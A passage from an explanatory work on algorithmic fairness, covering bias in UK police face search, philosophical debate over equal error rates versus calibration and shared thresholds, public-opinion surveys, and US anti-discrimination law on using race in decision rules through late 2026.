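British police can compare a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches that score above a similarity threshold, which is the same for everyone. The software takes no label for race or sex as an input, but a photograph of a face usually shows both.

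The National Physical Laboratory tested the software at the Home Office's request and measured its false positive rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the rate at one of the lower threshold settings was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

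The 5.5% rate for all Black people depends heavily on the share of women in the test searches. If it is a simple average, slightly more than half of the test searches for Black people must have been for women. If only a tenth of real searches for Black suspects are for women, the rate would be about 1.35%. That is still far above the White figure, but the average is a poor guide to any particular person's risk.

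A laboratory test avoids the missing-outcome problem because the testers know who is in each photograph. It also shows that this gap has a different cause from the one in COMPAS. The similarity score seems to mean different things in different groups, since when a person is not in the database, the software finds a close match far more often for a Black woman than for a White person. The score resembles the credit score in the first section that was ten points too low for group B. A separate threshold for each group could correct for this, but the police would have to record or guess each suspect's race and sex, and might then miss more of the people they are looking for.

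Police leaders instead moved the shared threshold. They had known about the bias since September 2024, DESIblitz reports. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

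Nobody has shown how many of the lost matches were correct. Going by the laboratory's figures, many could have been, because even for Black women, fewer than 10% of searches for absent people returned anyone. But results may be different for blurry images from real cases than for test photographs, and the police would not say which threshold they were using.

The public learned about the bias only in December 2025. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, called it a "concerning in-built bias". The deputy head of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

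The Home Office said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, in the words of another report in the AI Incident Database. A small test could miss a real difference between groups. At the old software's rate for White people, 2,500 searches would produce one false match on average. A group with no false matches in 2,500 searches could still have a true rate three times as high.

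### Blindness and corrections compared

| System | Group an input to the decision? | Correction | Did it last in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race: no | Calculated from published counts only | Not tried |
| New York judges | Judges could see race | Race-specific quotas, simulated | Not tried |
| New York risk score | Race: no | Features adjusted by race, past data | Not tried |
| Amsterdam model | No | Reweighted training data | No, the bias changed direction |
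| UK face search | No label, but the face reveals it | Higher shared threshold | No, police reversed it within a month |

None of the systems that lacked the group as an input had equal error rates. The judges and Amsterdam's caseworkers also had unequal error rates, so leaving out the group did not necessarily cause the systems' gaps. The gaps came from the other features, the training data or the photographs, which leaving out the group did not change.

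The two corrections used in real decisions both ignored group membership when deciding, and they failed for unrelated reasons. Amsterdam's reweighting stopped working on new applicants. The police threshold reduced the bias but lost more leads than the forces would accept. The corrections that use race looked better, at least in New York, but only in simulations and on past cases, where Amsterdam's reweighting had also looked good. Only a live trial with continued measurement could show whether they would still work if the defendants or the judges' behaviour changed.

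## Moral arguments and surveys about unequal errors and separate thresholds

Every system in the previous section made errors at different rates in different groups. ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed on the numbers for COMPAS but disagreed about which kind of equality was fair, so more data would not have ended their dispute. Philosophers have therefore looked at simpler cases where everyone knows the true chances and only the moral question is unresolved.

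### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who are each randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict who will get heads, and the obvious rule is to predict heads if the labeled chance is above one half. This rule ignores the room, and no other rule would do better on average.

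Suppose 12 people in room A have coins that land heads 75% of the time, and 8 have coins that do so 12.5% of the time. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land exactly in line with their labels, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| Of these, land tails | 3 | 4 |
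| Predicted tails | 8 | 10 |
| Of these, land heads | 1 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, so base rates can't explain the gap. The rule makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and therefore harder to predict.

Hedden considers this rule perfectly fair, in the sense that it treats nobody worse because of their room. Of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, it meets only calibration within each room and violates the other ten, including equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal precision. He concludes that fairness requires none of those ten, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

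Equalising the errors here would also mean levelling down, because room A would have at least eight mistakes instead of four and no one in room B would benefit.

The argument also applies to cases without coins, such as a calibrated score for loan defaults. If the applicants are sorted into two rooms at random, the error rates may well differ between the rooms. Injustice may have shaped the applicants' financial records, but in Hedden's view the score isn't unfair to anyone on account of their room.

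Hedden's coin rule is group-blind, but he doesn't insist on blindness. Suppose the labels are missing, and we know only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A calibrated score then has to use the room. Hedden allows that this might be a real dilemma, but he would rather give up blindness than calibration.

### Mistakes far from the cut-off

The coins illustrate *infra-marginality*, a problem that Ian Ayres described in 2002 in work on racial disparities in policing. Whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on how they treat people at the margin, close to the cut-off. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from the cut-off and easy to classify, so they can differ when the standard is the same and be equal when it isn't.

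Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness, using graded papers as an example. In a version with invented numbers, one examiner marks two classes, each with 50 papers that deserve to pass. Of these, 10 are borderline in the morning class and 30 in the afternoon class. The examiner never fails a clearly good paper, and wrongly fails one in five borderline papers in each class. The examiner therefore wrongly fails 2 of the 50 deserving papers in the morning class (4%) and 6 of the 50 in the afternoon class (12%).

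No student has a reason to wish they were in the other class, because the examiner would have treated the same paper in the same way. Trying to equalise the rates also leads to odd advice. If another 100 students with clearly good papers joined the afternoon class, its rate would fall to 4%, and the borderline students would be no better off. (Camp's imagined county, which lowered its false positive rate by arresting more low-risk people, makes the same point about policing.)

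This argument describes each student by the paper they wrote. But a student who knows only that their work deserves to pass, and which class they are in, has more reason to fear being wrongly failed if they are in the afternoon class. A defender of equal error rates could add that the afternoon class may have more borderline papers because it had a worse teacher. But that seems to be a complaint about the teaching, and changing the marks is a strange way to address it.

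Hardt and colleagues argued that equal error rates push institutions to collect better evidence about the group they predict worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a high false positive rate may have nothing to do with poor evidence. They used the Broward County records to estimate each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence. When a defendant who was later arrested for such an offence was compared with one who was not, the first had the higher estimate 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among White defendants, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. The false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants, who were also more often arrested for violence later (21%, compared with 12% of White defendants).

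Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions about Black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the 76% had fallen to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By then, chance rather than higher risk put Black defendants above the cut-off.

That is a serious objection to equalising false positive rates alone. It is a weaker objection to equalised odds, because with predictions that poor, the court would almost certainly miss far more reoffenders among Black defendants than among White defendants, and the difference in false negative rates would reveal the problem.

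### The same standard for people at equal risk

Equalising error rates usually takes separate thresholds, and the main moral objection to these is that people at equal risk then face different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive their preferred threshold from costs and benefits. Suppose detaining someone before trial does harm worth c, and preventing a violent crime is worth b. If the person would commit one with probability r, detention does more good than harm when

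$$r\,b>c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r>\frac{c}{b}.$$

The formula does not include the person's group, though knowing the group may help in estimating r. If preventing a crime does four times as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold is 25% for everyone.

With the Broward estimates, thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants equalise false positive rates with the least loss. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these numbers the other way round, but they then say that the White threshold is too strict, which fits only this order.) A court using these thresholds would detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

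By the court's own valuation, both decisions do more harm than good. If the harm of one detention is 1, jailing the White defendant prevents only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in harm from crime. Releasing the Black defendant avoids harm of 1 but allows 1.2 in harm from crime. Since victims of violent crime usually know the offender, Corbett-Davies and Goel expect much of the extra crime to fall on Black communities, while White defendants are detained needlessly. Each group could be better off with the shared threshold.

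This conclusion depends on accurate estimates of risk. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, a shared threshold on arrest risk holds that group to a stricter standard. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a classifier departs from a single threshold on people's true risk, and proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers depart from it less, both overall and within each group. The proof requires accurate outcome data, though, so a model that predicts biased arrests very well could still be far from a single standard for behaviour.

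The argument also assumes that the costs are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that they may not be, and cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq on the possibility that detaining Black defendants does more social harm. If it did a quarter more harm, the formula would put the threshold for Black defendants at 1.25/4, or about 31%. The reasoning that supported a shared threshold would then support separate ones, but these would equalise error rates only by chance.

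Defenders of equalised odds also need an assumption about how much harm or benefit each result brings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* shows that if each result is worth the same to members of every group, equalised odds gives people with the same outcome the same expected benefit, whichever group they belong to. Suppose instead that wrongful detention does 1 unit of harm in one group and 1.5 in another, perhaps because people in the second group are more likely to lose their jobs. If both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, the expected harm to someone who would not offend is 0.2 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Anyone who supports equal error rates because they spread harm evenly should then want a lower false positive rate in the second group.

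*Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) argues that a good reason to equalise error rates doesn't automatically justify the method used. It assesses separate and random thresholds individually and concludes that the case for each depends on the social context, even when the fairness criterion is the same. For example, a separate threshold that makes up for a biased score is easier to defend than one that overrides an accurate score.

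In a longer 2023 version of their paper, written with three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel propose judging decision rules by their consequences instead of by any formal criterion. They prove that when a college wants students to be both well prepared and diverse, following common fairness criteria almost always leads to an admissions policy that another available policy would beat on both counts. The college can find a better policy by deciding openly how much diversity is worth, which may mean taking group membership into account. But people who disagree about that will also disagree about the policy, and equal error rates can look attractive partly because they seem to avoid the argument.

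### When a gap is a warning

In 2020, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended a version of a weaker claim, that unequal error rates are a reason to suspect unfairness. In Hedden's summary, she compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. If the ratio is much higher for one group, the tool may be resolving doubtful cases against that group and in favour of the other. In ProPublica's counts, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as potential evidence of unfairness but doesn't require equal ratios.

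The argument depends on the ratio reflecting how heavily the decision-maker weighs each kind of mistake, but the distribution of risk within a group also affects the ratio. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the cut-off of one half gives both kinds of mistake equal weight in both rooms. A difference in ratios is therefore good evidence of a double standard only for someone who already knows how risk is distributed in each group.

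Still, error rates can reveal discrimination that calibration misses. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and does so by scoring everyone on postcode alone. Suppose 60% of applicants from one postcode and 80% from another would repay, regardless of group. The bank lends only to applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is above 70%, so it refuses everyone from the first postcode. If 90% of group B and 20% of group A live there, the scores are calibrated in both groups, but the bank refuses 87% of the applicants in group B who would repay and 16% of those in group A.

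Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this discriminatory because the bank ignores evidence such as income and credit history, and loses profit by doing so. A test of equal opportunity would flag this bank, but it would also flag an honest bank that had no better evidence than postcode. An auditor who finds a gap therefore still has to find out what other evidence the bank could have used.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that a just world might have equal error rates, but a gap in the actual world does not show what caused it, who is responsible, or whether closing it would help. Similarly, they argue that an ideal society might have no reason to notice race, but race-blind policies today could block attempts to repair past discrimination. Equal error rates can also hide injustice. A judge who refuses parole to everyone has the same error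 rates for all groups, but still wrongs every prisoner who deserved release.

Group-blindness and equal error rates don't rule out unfairness that happened earlier. *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, by Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, discusses cases in which group membership affects whether someone becomes qualified. Suppose an employer has a perfect test for a skill that one group never had the chance to learn. The employer can ignore group membership and make no errors in either group, but the competition still fails what philosophers call substantive equality of opportunity, which also requires everyone to have had enough opportunity to develop the qualifications.

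### Are people like coins?

Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect anyone's coin. Race and sex differ in both respects. Hedden agrees, but replies that one fair rule with unequal errors is enough to show that fairness doesn't require equal errors.

A defender can answer that the requirement covers only socially important groups. It needs some such limit, because if error rates were equal across every possible grouping, everyone with the same outcome would need the same chance of a positive prediction. Only a perfect predictor or a rule that ignores the evidence could achieve that. But the defender must explain why unequal errors are unfair between races and not between the rooms in Hedden's example. If the explanation is a history of oppression, or the harm wrong decisions do to people who are already disadvantaged, Hedden can say that the unfairness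 lies in that history or harm and not in the predictions. He accepts that such harm can be a good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm.

Hertweck (2023) gives a different reply in *People are not coins*, developed with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The label on a coin is about that coin alone, whereas a reoffending score comes from data about other people, and a court applies it to a defendant because the defendant resembles them. Hertweck and colleagues consider this a moral difference. Statistical criteria might therefore be required for predictions about people from group data, even though they are not required for coins.

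This reply weakens the inference from coins to courts, but it doesn't show that error rates must be equal. It is also weaker against Hedden's second example, in which a real score, based on data about other people, has different error rates for people randomly assigned to two rooms. The predictions in that example are the same kind that courts use, and only the groups are artificial.

Some philosophers who regard equalised odds as a requirement of fairness respond by changing what counts as an error. In the coin example, they can define a "heads person" as someone whose coin *favours* heads, however it lands. Hedden's rule then classifies everybody correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms and equalised odds holds.

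In bail decisions, this means a false positive is the detention of someone whose true risk is below the threshold, whether or not they go on to offend. The infra-marginality problem then disappears, because a court that knew everyone's true risk and applied one threshold would make no errors in any group. Any gap in error rates between groups would have to come from faulty evidence or unequal thresholds.

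Faulty evidence is a plausible source of unfairness. People from disadvantaged groups often have records that make them look riskier than they are. For example, a questionnaire that counts unemployment as a sign of risk will lead a court to overestimate the risk posed by a low-risk person who lives where there are few jobs. In that case, the group with more false positives has a complaint that the coin example doesn't address, because the coins had accurate labels.

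However, nobody can observe the new error rates. Court records show whether a person was arrested again, but not whether their risk had been 20% or 30%, so we can't tell from the gaps in the previous section whether COMPAS or New York's judges violate the revised criterion. That criterion can also still conflict with calibration. If group membership predicts risk in a way that no other available evidence does, a calibrated score has to use it, and low-risk people in the higher-risk group will be more likely to end up above the threshold.

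Much of this disagreement is about what makes two people alike for the purposes of a decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit and harm, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. Suppose the fact that someone would repay a loan justifies giving it to them. Then two people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan, as equal opportunity requires. Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. If the justification is instead the person's chance of repaying, given the evidence, the principle requires the same treatment for people with the same chance of repaying, which a shared threshold provides.

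Both views have uncomfortable consequences. The first implies that a lender owes equal treatment to people who would repay, even though nobody knows yet that they would and the lender can't tell them apart from defaulters. The second implies that a person who would certainly have repaid has no complaint about being refused, as long as the lender also refuses others with similar evidence. The deterrence argument described earlier supports the first view when people choose their outcome, because equal error rates then give everyone the same incentive to behave well. It doesn't support it for outcomes like illness, which people mostly don't choose.

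Opponents of equal error rates often favor calibration instead, but philosophers dispute that criterion as well. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that we don't usually consider ordinary hiring unfairly biased because it lacks calibration, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz, in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), argue that calibration is required only in some situations, and that examples about error rates don't generalise either. If they are right, the coin example shows only that equal error rates are not a universal requirement. Someone could still require them in criminal trials, say, while accepting a shared threshold for loans.

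Others try to avoid choosing between equal error rates and equal precision or calibration. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, compares matched people from each group instead of whole groups, so that equal error rates and equal precision no longer conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker condition, "Spanning", that is compatible with equalised odds even when prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. Both proposals change at least one of the original demands, so neither helps someone who insists on full calibration and equal error rates for whole groups.

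Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, criticises fairness through unawareness, which he regards as still the dominant approach. He separates the fairness of a procedure from justice in who gains and loses, and argues, contrary to a widespread view, that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion. On his approach, as on Hedden's, a rule can be procedurally fair and society can still have good reason to change who benefits from it.

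### What surveys have found

Public opinion matters here because people have to live under these rules and both sides appeal to intuition. In 2021, Julian Nyarko, Sharad Goel and Roseanna Sommers published randomised experiments in which they asked members of the public, computer scientists and lawyers whether an algorithm should use race or gender to predict the risk that defendants pose before trial. Most people initially disliked the idea. Support rose substantially among those who first read a short passage explaining that a blind algorithm could lead courts to detain more Black or female defendants, and the effect was similar in all three populations.

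Many participants seem to see blindness as a way to protect disadvantaged groups, which they will give up if it does the opposite. This differs from the principled position that race should never change a decision. But the passage told people about one particular consequence, and it might have had less effect if it had also mentioned that equalising error rates can mean different thresholds for people at equal risk. The experiments show that opinions respond to information, but they don't show what people would think after hearing the whole debate.

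Other studies examined which kind of equality people prefer. Srivastava (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates, came closest to people's judgements in two scenarios. This held even when the researchers explained the more complicated definitions and made them easier to apply. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) cites such results as a reason for using demographic parity as its fairness measure.

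In a 2020 experiment, Galen Harrison and colleagues asked 502 people recruited online through Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of imperfect models for granting bail. One model in each pair equalised one property between racial groups but not another, and the other model did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and each side of every trade-off had a sizeable number of strong supporters.

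These findings can be partly reconciled. Someone can care most about equal acceptance rates and still prefer equal false positive rates when the only alternative is equal accuracy. The form of the question also matters, because a person who sees a list of decisions may notice how many people from each group were accepted without working out how many of them deserved it.

Hardt and colleagues pointed out that demographic parity, taken literally, would make even a perfect predictor unfair whenever base rates differ. Some participants may accept that, while others may doubt that the recorded base rates are accurate, which would be a reasonable worry in criminal justice. Researchers would have to ask participants directly about perfect prediction to separate these explanations.

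*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to the question of separate thresholds. In two experiments, on hiring and bail, a total of 1,193 participants rated three kinds of algorithm for fairness, trust and objectivity, and said whether they would support using them. A "fair" algorithm decided independently of demographic group, an "affirmative" one favoured historically marginalised groups, and a "discriminatory" one favoured privileged groups.

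People across the political spectrum liked the fair algorithm and disliked the discriminatory one. White and non-White participants' average ratings of the fair algorithm differed by less than 0.2 points on every measure, which chance could easily explain. Liberals and racial minorities rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives and White participants rated it about as badly as the discriminatory one, partly because people disagreed about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

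That disagreement is likely to extend to separate thresholds. If a court introduced them to equalise errors, some people would probably see a correction and others discrimination. The study did not test that case directly. An algorithm that favours a marginalised group is different from one that adjusts its thresholds until the error rates match, which can even favour the group that was already better off.

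People may also fail to notice when a rule treats groups differently. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that explaining a model's predictions helped participants recognise bias when the model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy. Telling them about the proxy and the model's bias helped. A group-blind rule that relies on proxies may therefore meet less opposition than openly using separate thresholds, even when the two lead to similar decisions.

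Surveys can show which rules people would trust, which explanations they understand, and whether their support for a group-blind rule depends on its results. This helps a court or bank that needs public acceptance. Surveys can't establish whether arrests are a good record of crime, how much harm a wrongful detention does, or whether people should count as alike based on their actual outcomes or their estimated risks. A majority can also approve of a rule that is unfair to a minority. Even if most people wanted a rule that ignores race, has equal error rates and predicts well, no such rule would be possible where the evidence is like income in the earlier example.

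## What the law allows

A bank, employer or court that wants equal error rates can use group data in three ways. It can set a separate threshold for each group. It can train a group-blind rule on records that include people's groups. Or it can leave the rule alone and use group data only to measure its errors. None of the statutes described below requires equal error rates, so the law matters here mainly because it restricts these methods. For race, the rough position in late 2026 is:

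| | Separate thresholds | Group data in training only | Group data for checking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job tests, United States | Banned since 1991 | Disputed | Allowed |
| Courts and other public bodies, United States | Almost never allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Consumer credit, United States | Not allowed | Disputed | Allowed as a self-test |
| European Union | Usually unlawful | Data rules allow it under conditions; discrimination law is unsettled | Allowed under conditions |

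### Job tests and the ban of 1991

In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed an early form of equal opportunity, under which applicants who would succeed in a job should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. An employer could meet this standard by using a different test cut-off for each group. Anne Cleary had proposed a different standard in 1968, close to calibration, under which a test is fair if the same score predicts the same performance in every group.

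Government employment offices soon began adjusting scores by race, though with a different aim. In the 1980s, many used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide whom to refer to employers. They converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, which was Black, Hispanic or everyone else. For example, if a score of 300 beat 70% of Black applicants and 45% of White applicants, the office would report it as 70 for a Black applicant and 45 for a White applicant. An employer who hired everyone above the 60th percentile would then hire the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

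A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the practice in *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989) and defended adjustment on grounds much closer to Cole's. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores, so employers who relied on raw scores would reject a larger share of capable Black and Hispanic applicants than of other capable applicants. The committee thought able workers should have about the same chance of a referral whatever their group.

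Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991 (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)), employers may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter" test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act makes no exception for cut-offs that equalise error rates, and it also bans adding ten points to group B's scores. It doesn't define "test", so an employer might argue that a score calculated from résumés isn't one. But hiring by separate standards would still risk breaking an older and broader rule.

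### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits it in employment. *Disparate impact* occurs when an employer applies the same requirement to everyone, but the requirement excludes more of one group and lacks an adequate justification.

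The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither had much to do with performing the jobs. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful anyway.

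Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, in the same Act that banned separate cut-offs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes how a case proceeds:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
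3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The first step normally compares selection rates, not error rates. Software designers often use the "four-fifths rule", which treats a practice as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it often flags harmless practices and misses harmful ones. The bank in the first section had equal error rates but accepted 50% of group A and 38% of group B. An employer with those selection rates would fail the four-fifths rule, because group B's rate is only 76% of group A's.

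Error rates could matter at the later steps. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, also say that a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without performing correspondingly worse in the job. A worker might use unequal true positive rates to show this. At the third step, the worker could propose a rule that hires more evenly and has smaller gaps in error rates. In Hou and Zhang's census test, a stricter limit more than halved a group-blind rule's gap and raised its error rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. If a hiring rule behaved the same way, a judge would have to decide whether the two versions were equally effective.

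*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) restricts when an employer may correct results by race to avoid a disparate-impact claim. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, and 25 of 43 White, 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates passed. The city threw out the results of this exam and a similar one for captains because it expected a lawsuit over the disparity. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The difference in pass rates was not enough evidence on its own.

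Nobody could have calculated the exam's error rates, because nobody knew which of the firefighters who failed would have made good lieutenants. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Defenders of using group data to train a decision rule rely heavily on this distinction between acting before a test and acting after it.

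### Courts, universities and other public bodies

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The decision rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which applies to institutions that receive federal money. A public body that classifies people by race must pass *strict scrutiny*, which means it must have a compelling reason and may use race only as far as that reason requires. The Court found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, that race counted against some applicants, and that the programmes had no end point.

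Equal error rates are easy to measure once outcomes are known, so the first objection might not apply to them, but they are more vulnerable to the other two. Under the thresholds that equalised false positive rates in Broward County, race would count against every White defendant whose risk was between 17% and 31%. The court would also have to keep the two thresholds for as long as the groups' risks differed.

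According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a government may use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A gap in error rates doesn't identify such discrimination, because Camp's theorem shows that differences in base rates alone can produce a gap.

Courts are less strict about sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using a version of COMPAS that took sex into account, because this made the scores more accurate. The defendant argued that this violated due process but made no equal protection claim, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a public body may use sex in this way. The ruling also concerned how the score was calculated, and it would be harder to defend setting a lower threshold for men than for women.

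### Lending under Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, sex, religion and national origin. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules. Lenders generally may not ask applicants about these characteristics, but the FDIC's guide for bank examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, lists exceptions for government monitoring and self-tests. Mortgage lenders, for example, must collect data on applicants' race and sex for monitoring but may not use it to decide who gets a loan.

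These rules rule out Hardt and colleagues' correction for race or sex, because it requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound credit score may use it as long as being 62 or older doesn't lower an applicant's score.

Lenders may legally check error rates by race, but this is often difficult because, outside mortgages, they seldom know their borrowers' race and have to estimate it, typically from surnames and addresses. The law is less clear on using such data in training. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* bars lenders from using self-test data to evaluate creditworthiness, but it's arguable whether choosing between two finished models counts as evaluating creditworthiness.

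Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. In its example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but a lender could probably keep the requirement if income was demonstrably related to repayment. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test on the grounds that the Act contains no language about effects and that the Supreme Court has never read disparate impact into it. The Federal Reserve Board had based the test on committee reports from 1975 and 1976, which said Congress wanted courts to follow *Griggs*.

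The same rule removed the clearest legal way to set separate standards for different groups. Lenders could previously run *special purpose credit programmes* for people who probably wouldn't get credit on normal terms, and could require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, programmes offered by for-profit organisations may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as that characteristic. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

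Such programmes were never designed to equalise error rates. But a lender could have used one to approve more good borrowers in a group that its ordinary score worked badly for, without raising the threshold for anyone else.

### Executive Order 14281 and the position in late 2026

The credit rule was part of a wider campaign against disparate-impact liability. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". A president can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the order worked through the agencies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directed them to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits and settlements. It also directed the Attorney General to repeal or amend the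 Title VI regulations that allowed for disparate-impact liability.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to close nearly all pending cases based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Paretti, in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, expected the agency to send the workers letters allowing them to sue on their own. The Justice Department revised its Title VI regulations in December. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department made a similar change for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others,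 won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

The Office of Legal Counsel went furthest in its opinion of 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. It interpreted disparate impact as only a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It relied on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited claims under one section of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

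The opinion would make each step of a case harder for the worker. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless they were irrational. The worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that an alternative worked just as well and cost no more. A rule like the one in the census test might not count as working just as well, because it was a tenth of a point less accurate.

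This is the administration's interpretation, and courts do not have to follow it. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law remain available. The 1991 provisions are still in force. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact also still stands, which matters for mortgages. States also bring their own cases. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender whose model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The state said this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants.

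The credit rule is in litigation. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second suit to overturn it on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. By then, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal for review that would withdraw the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

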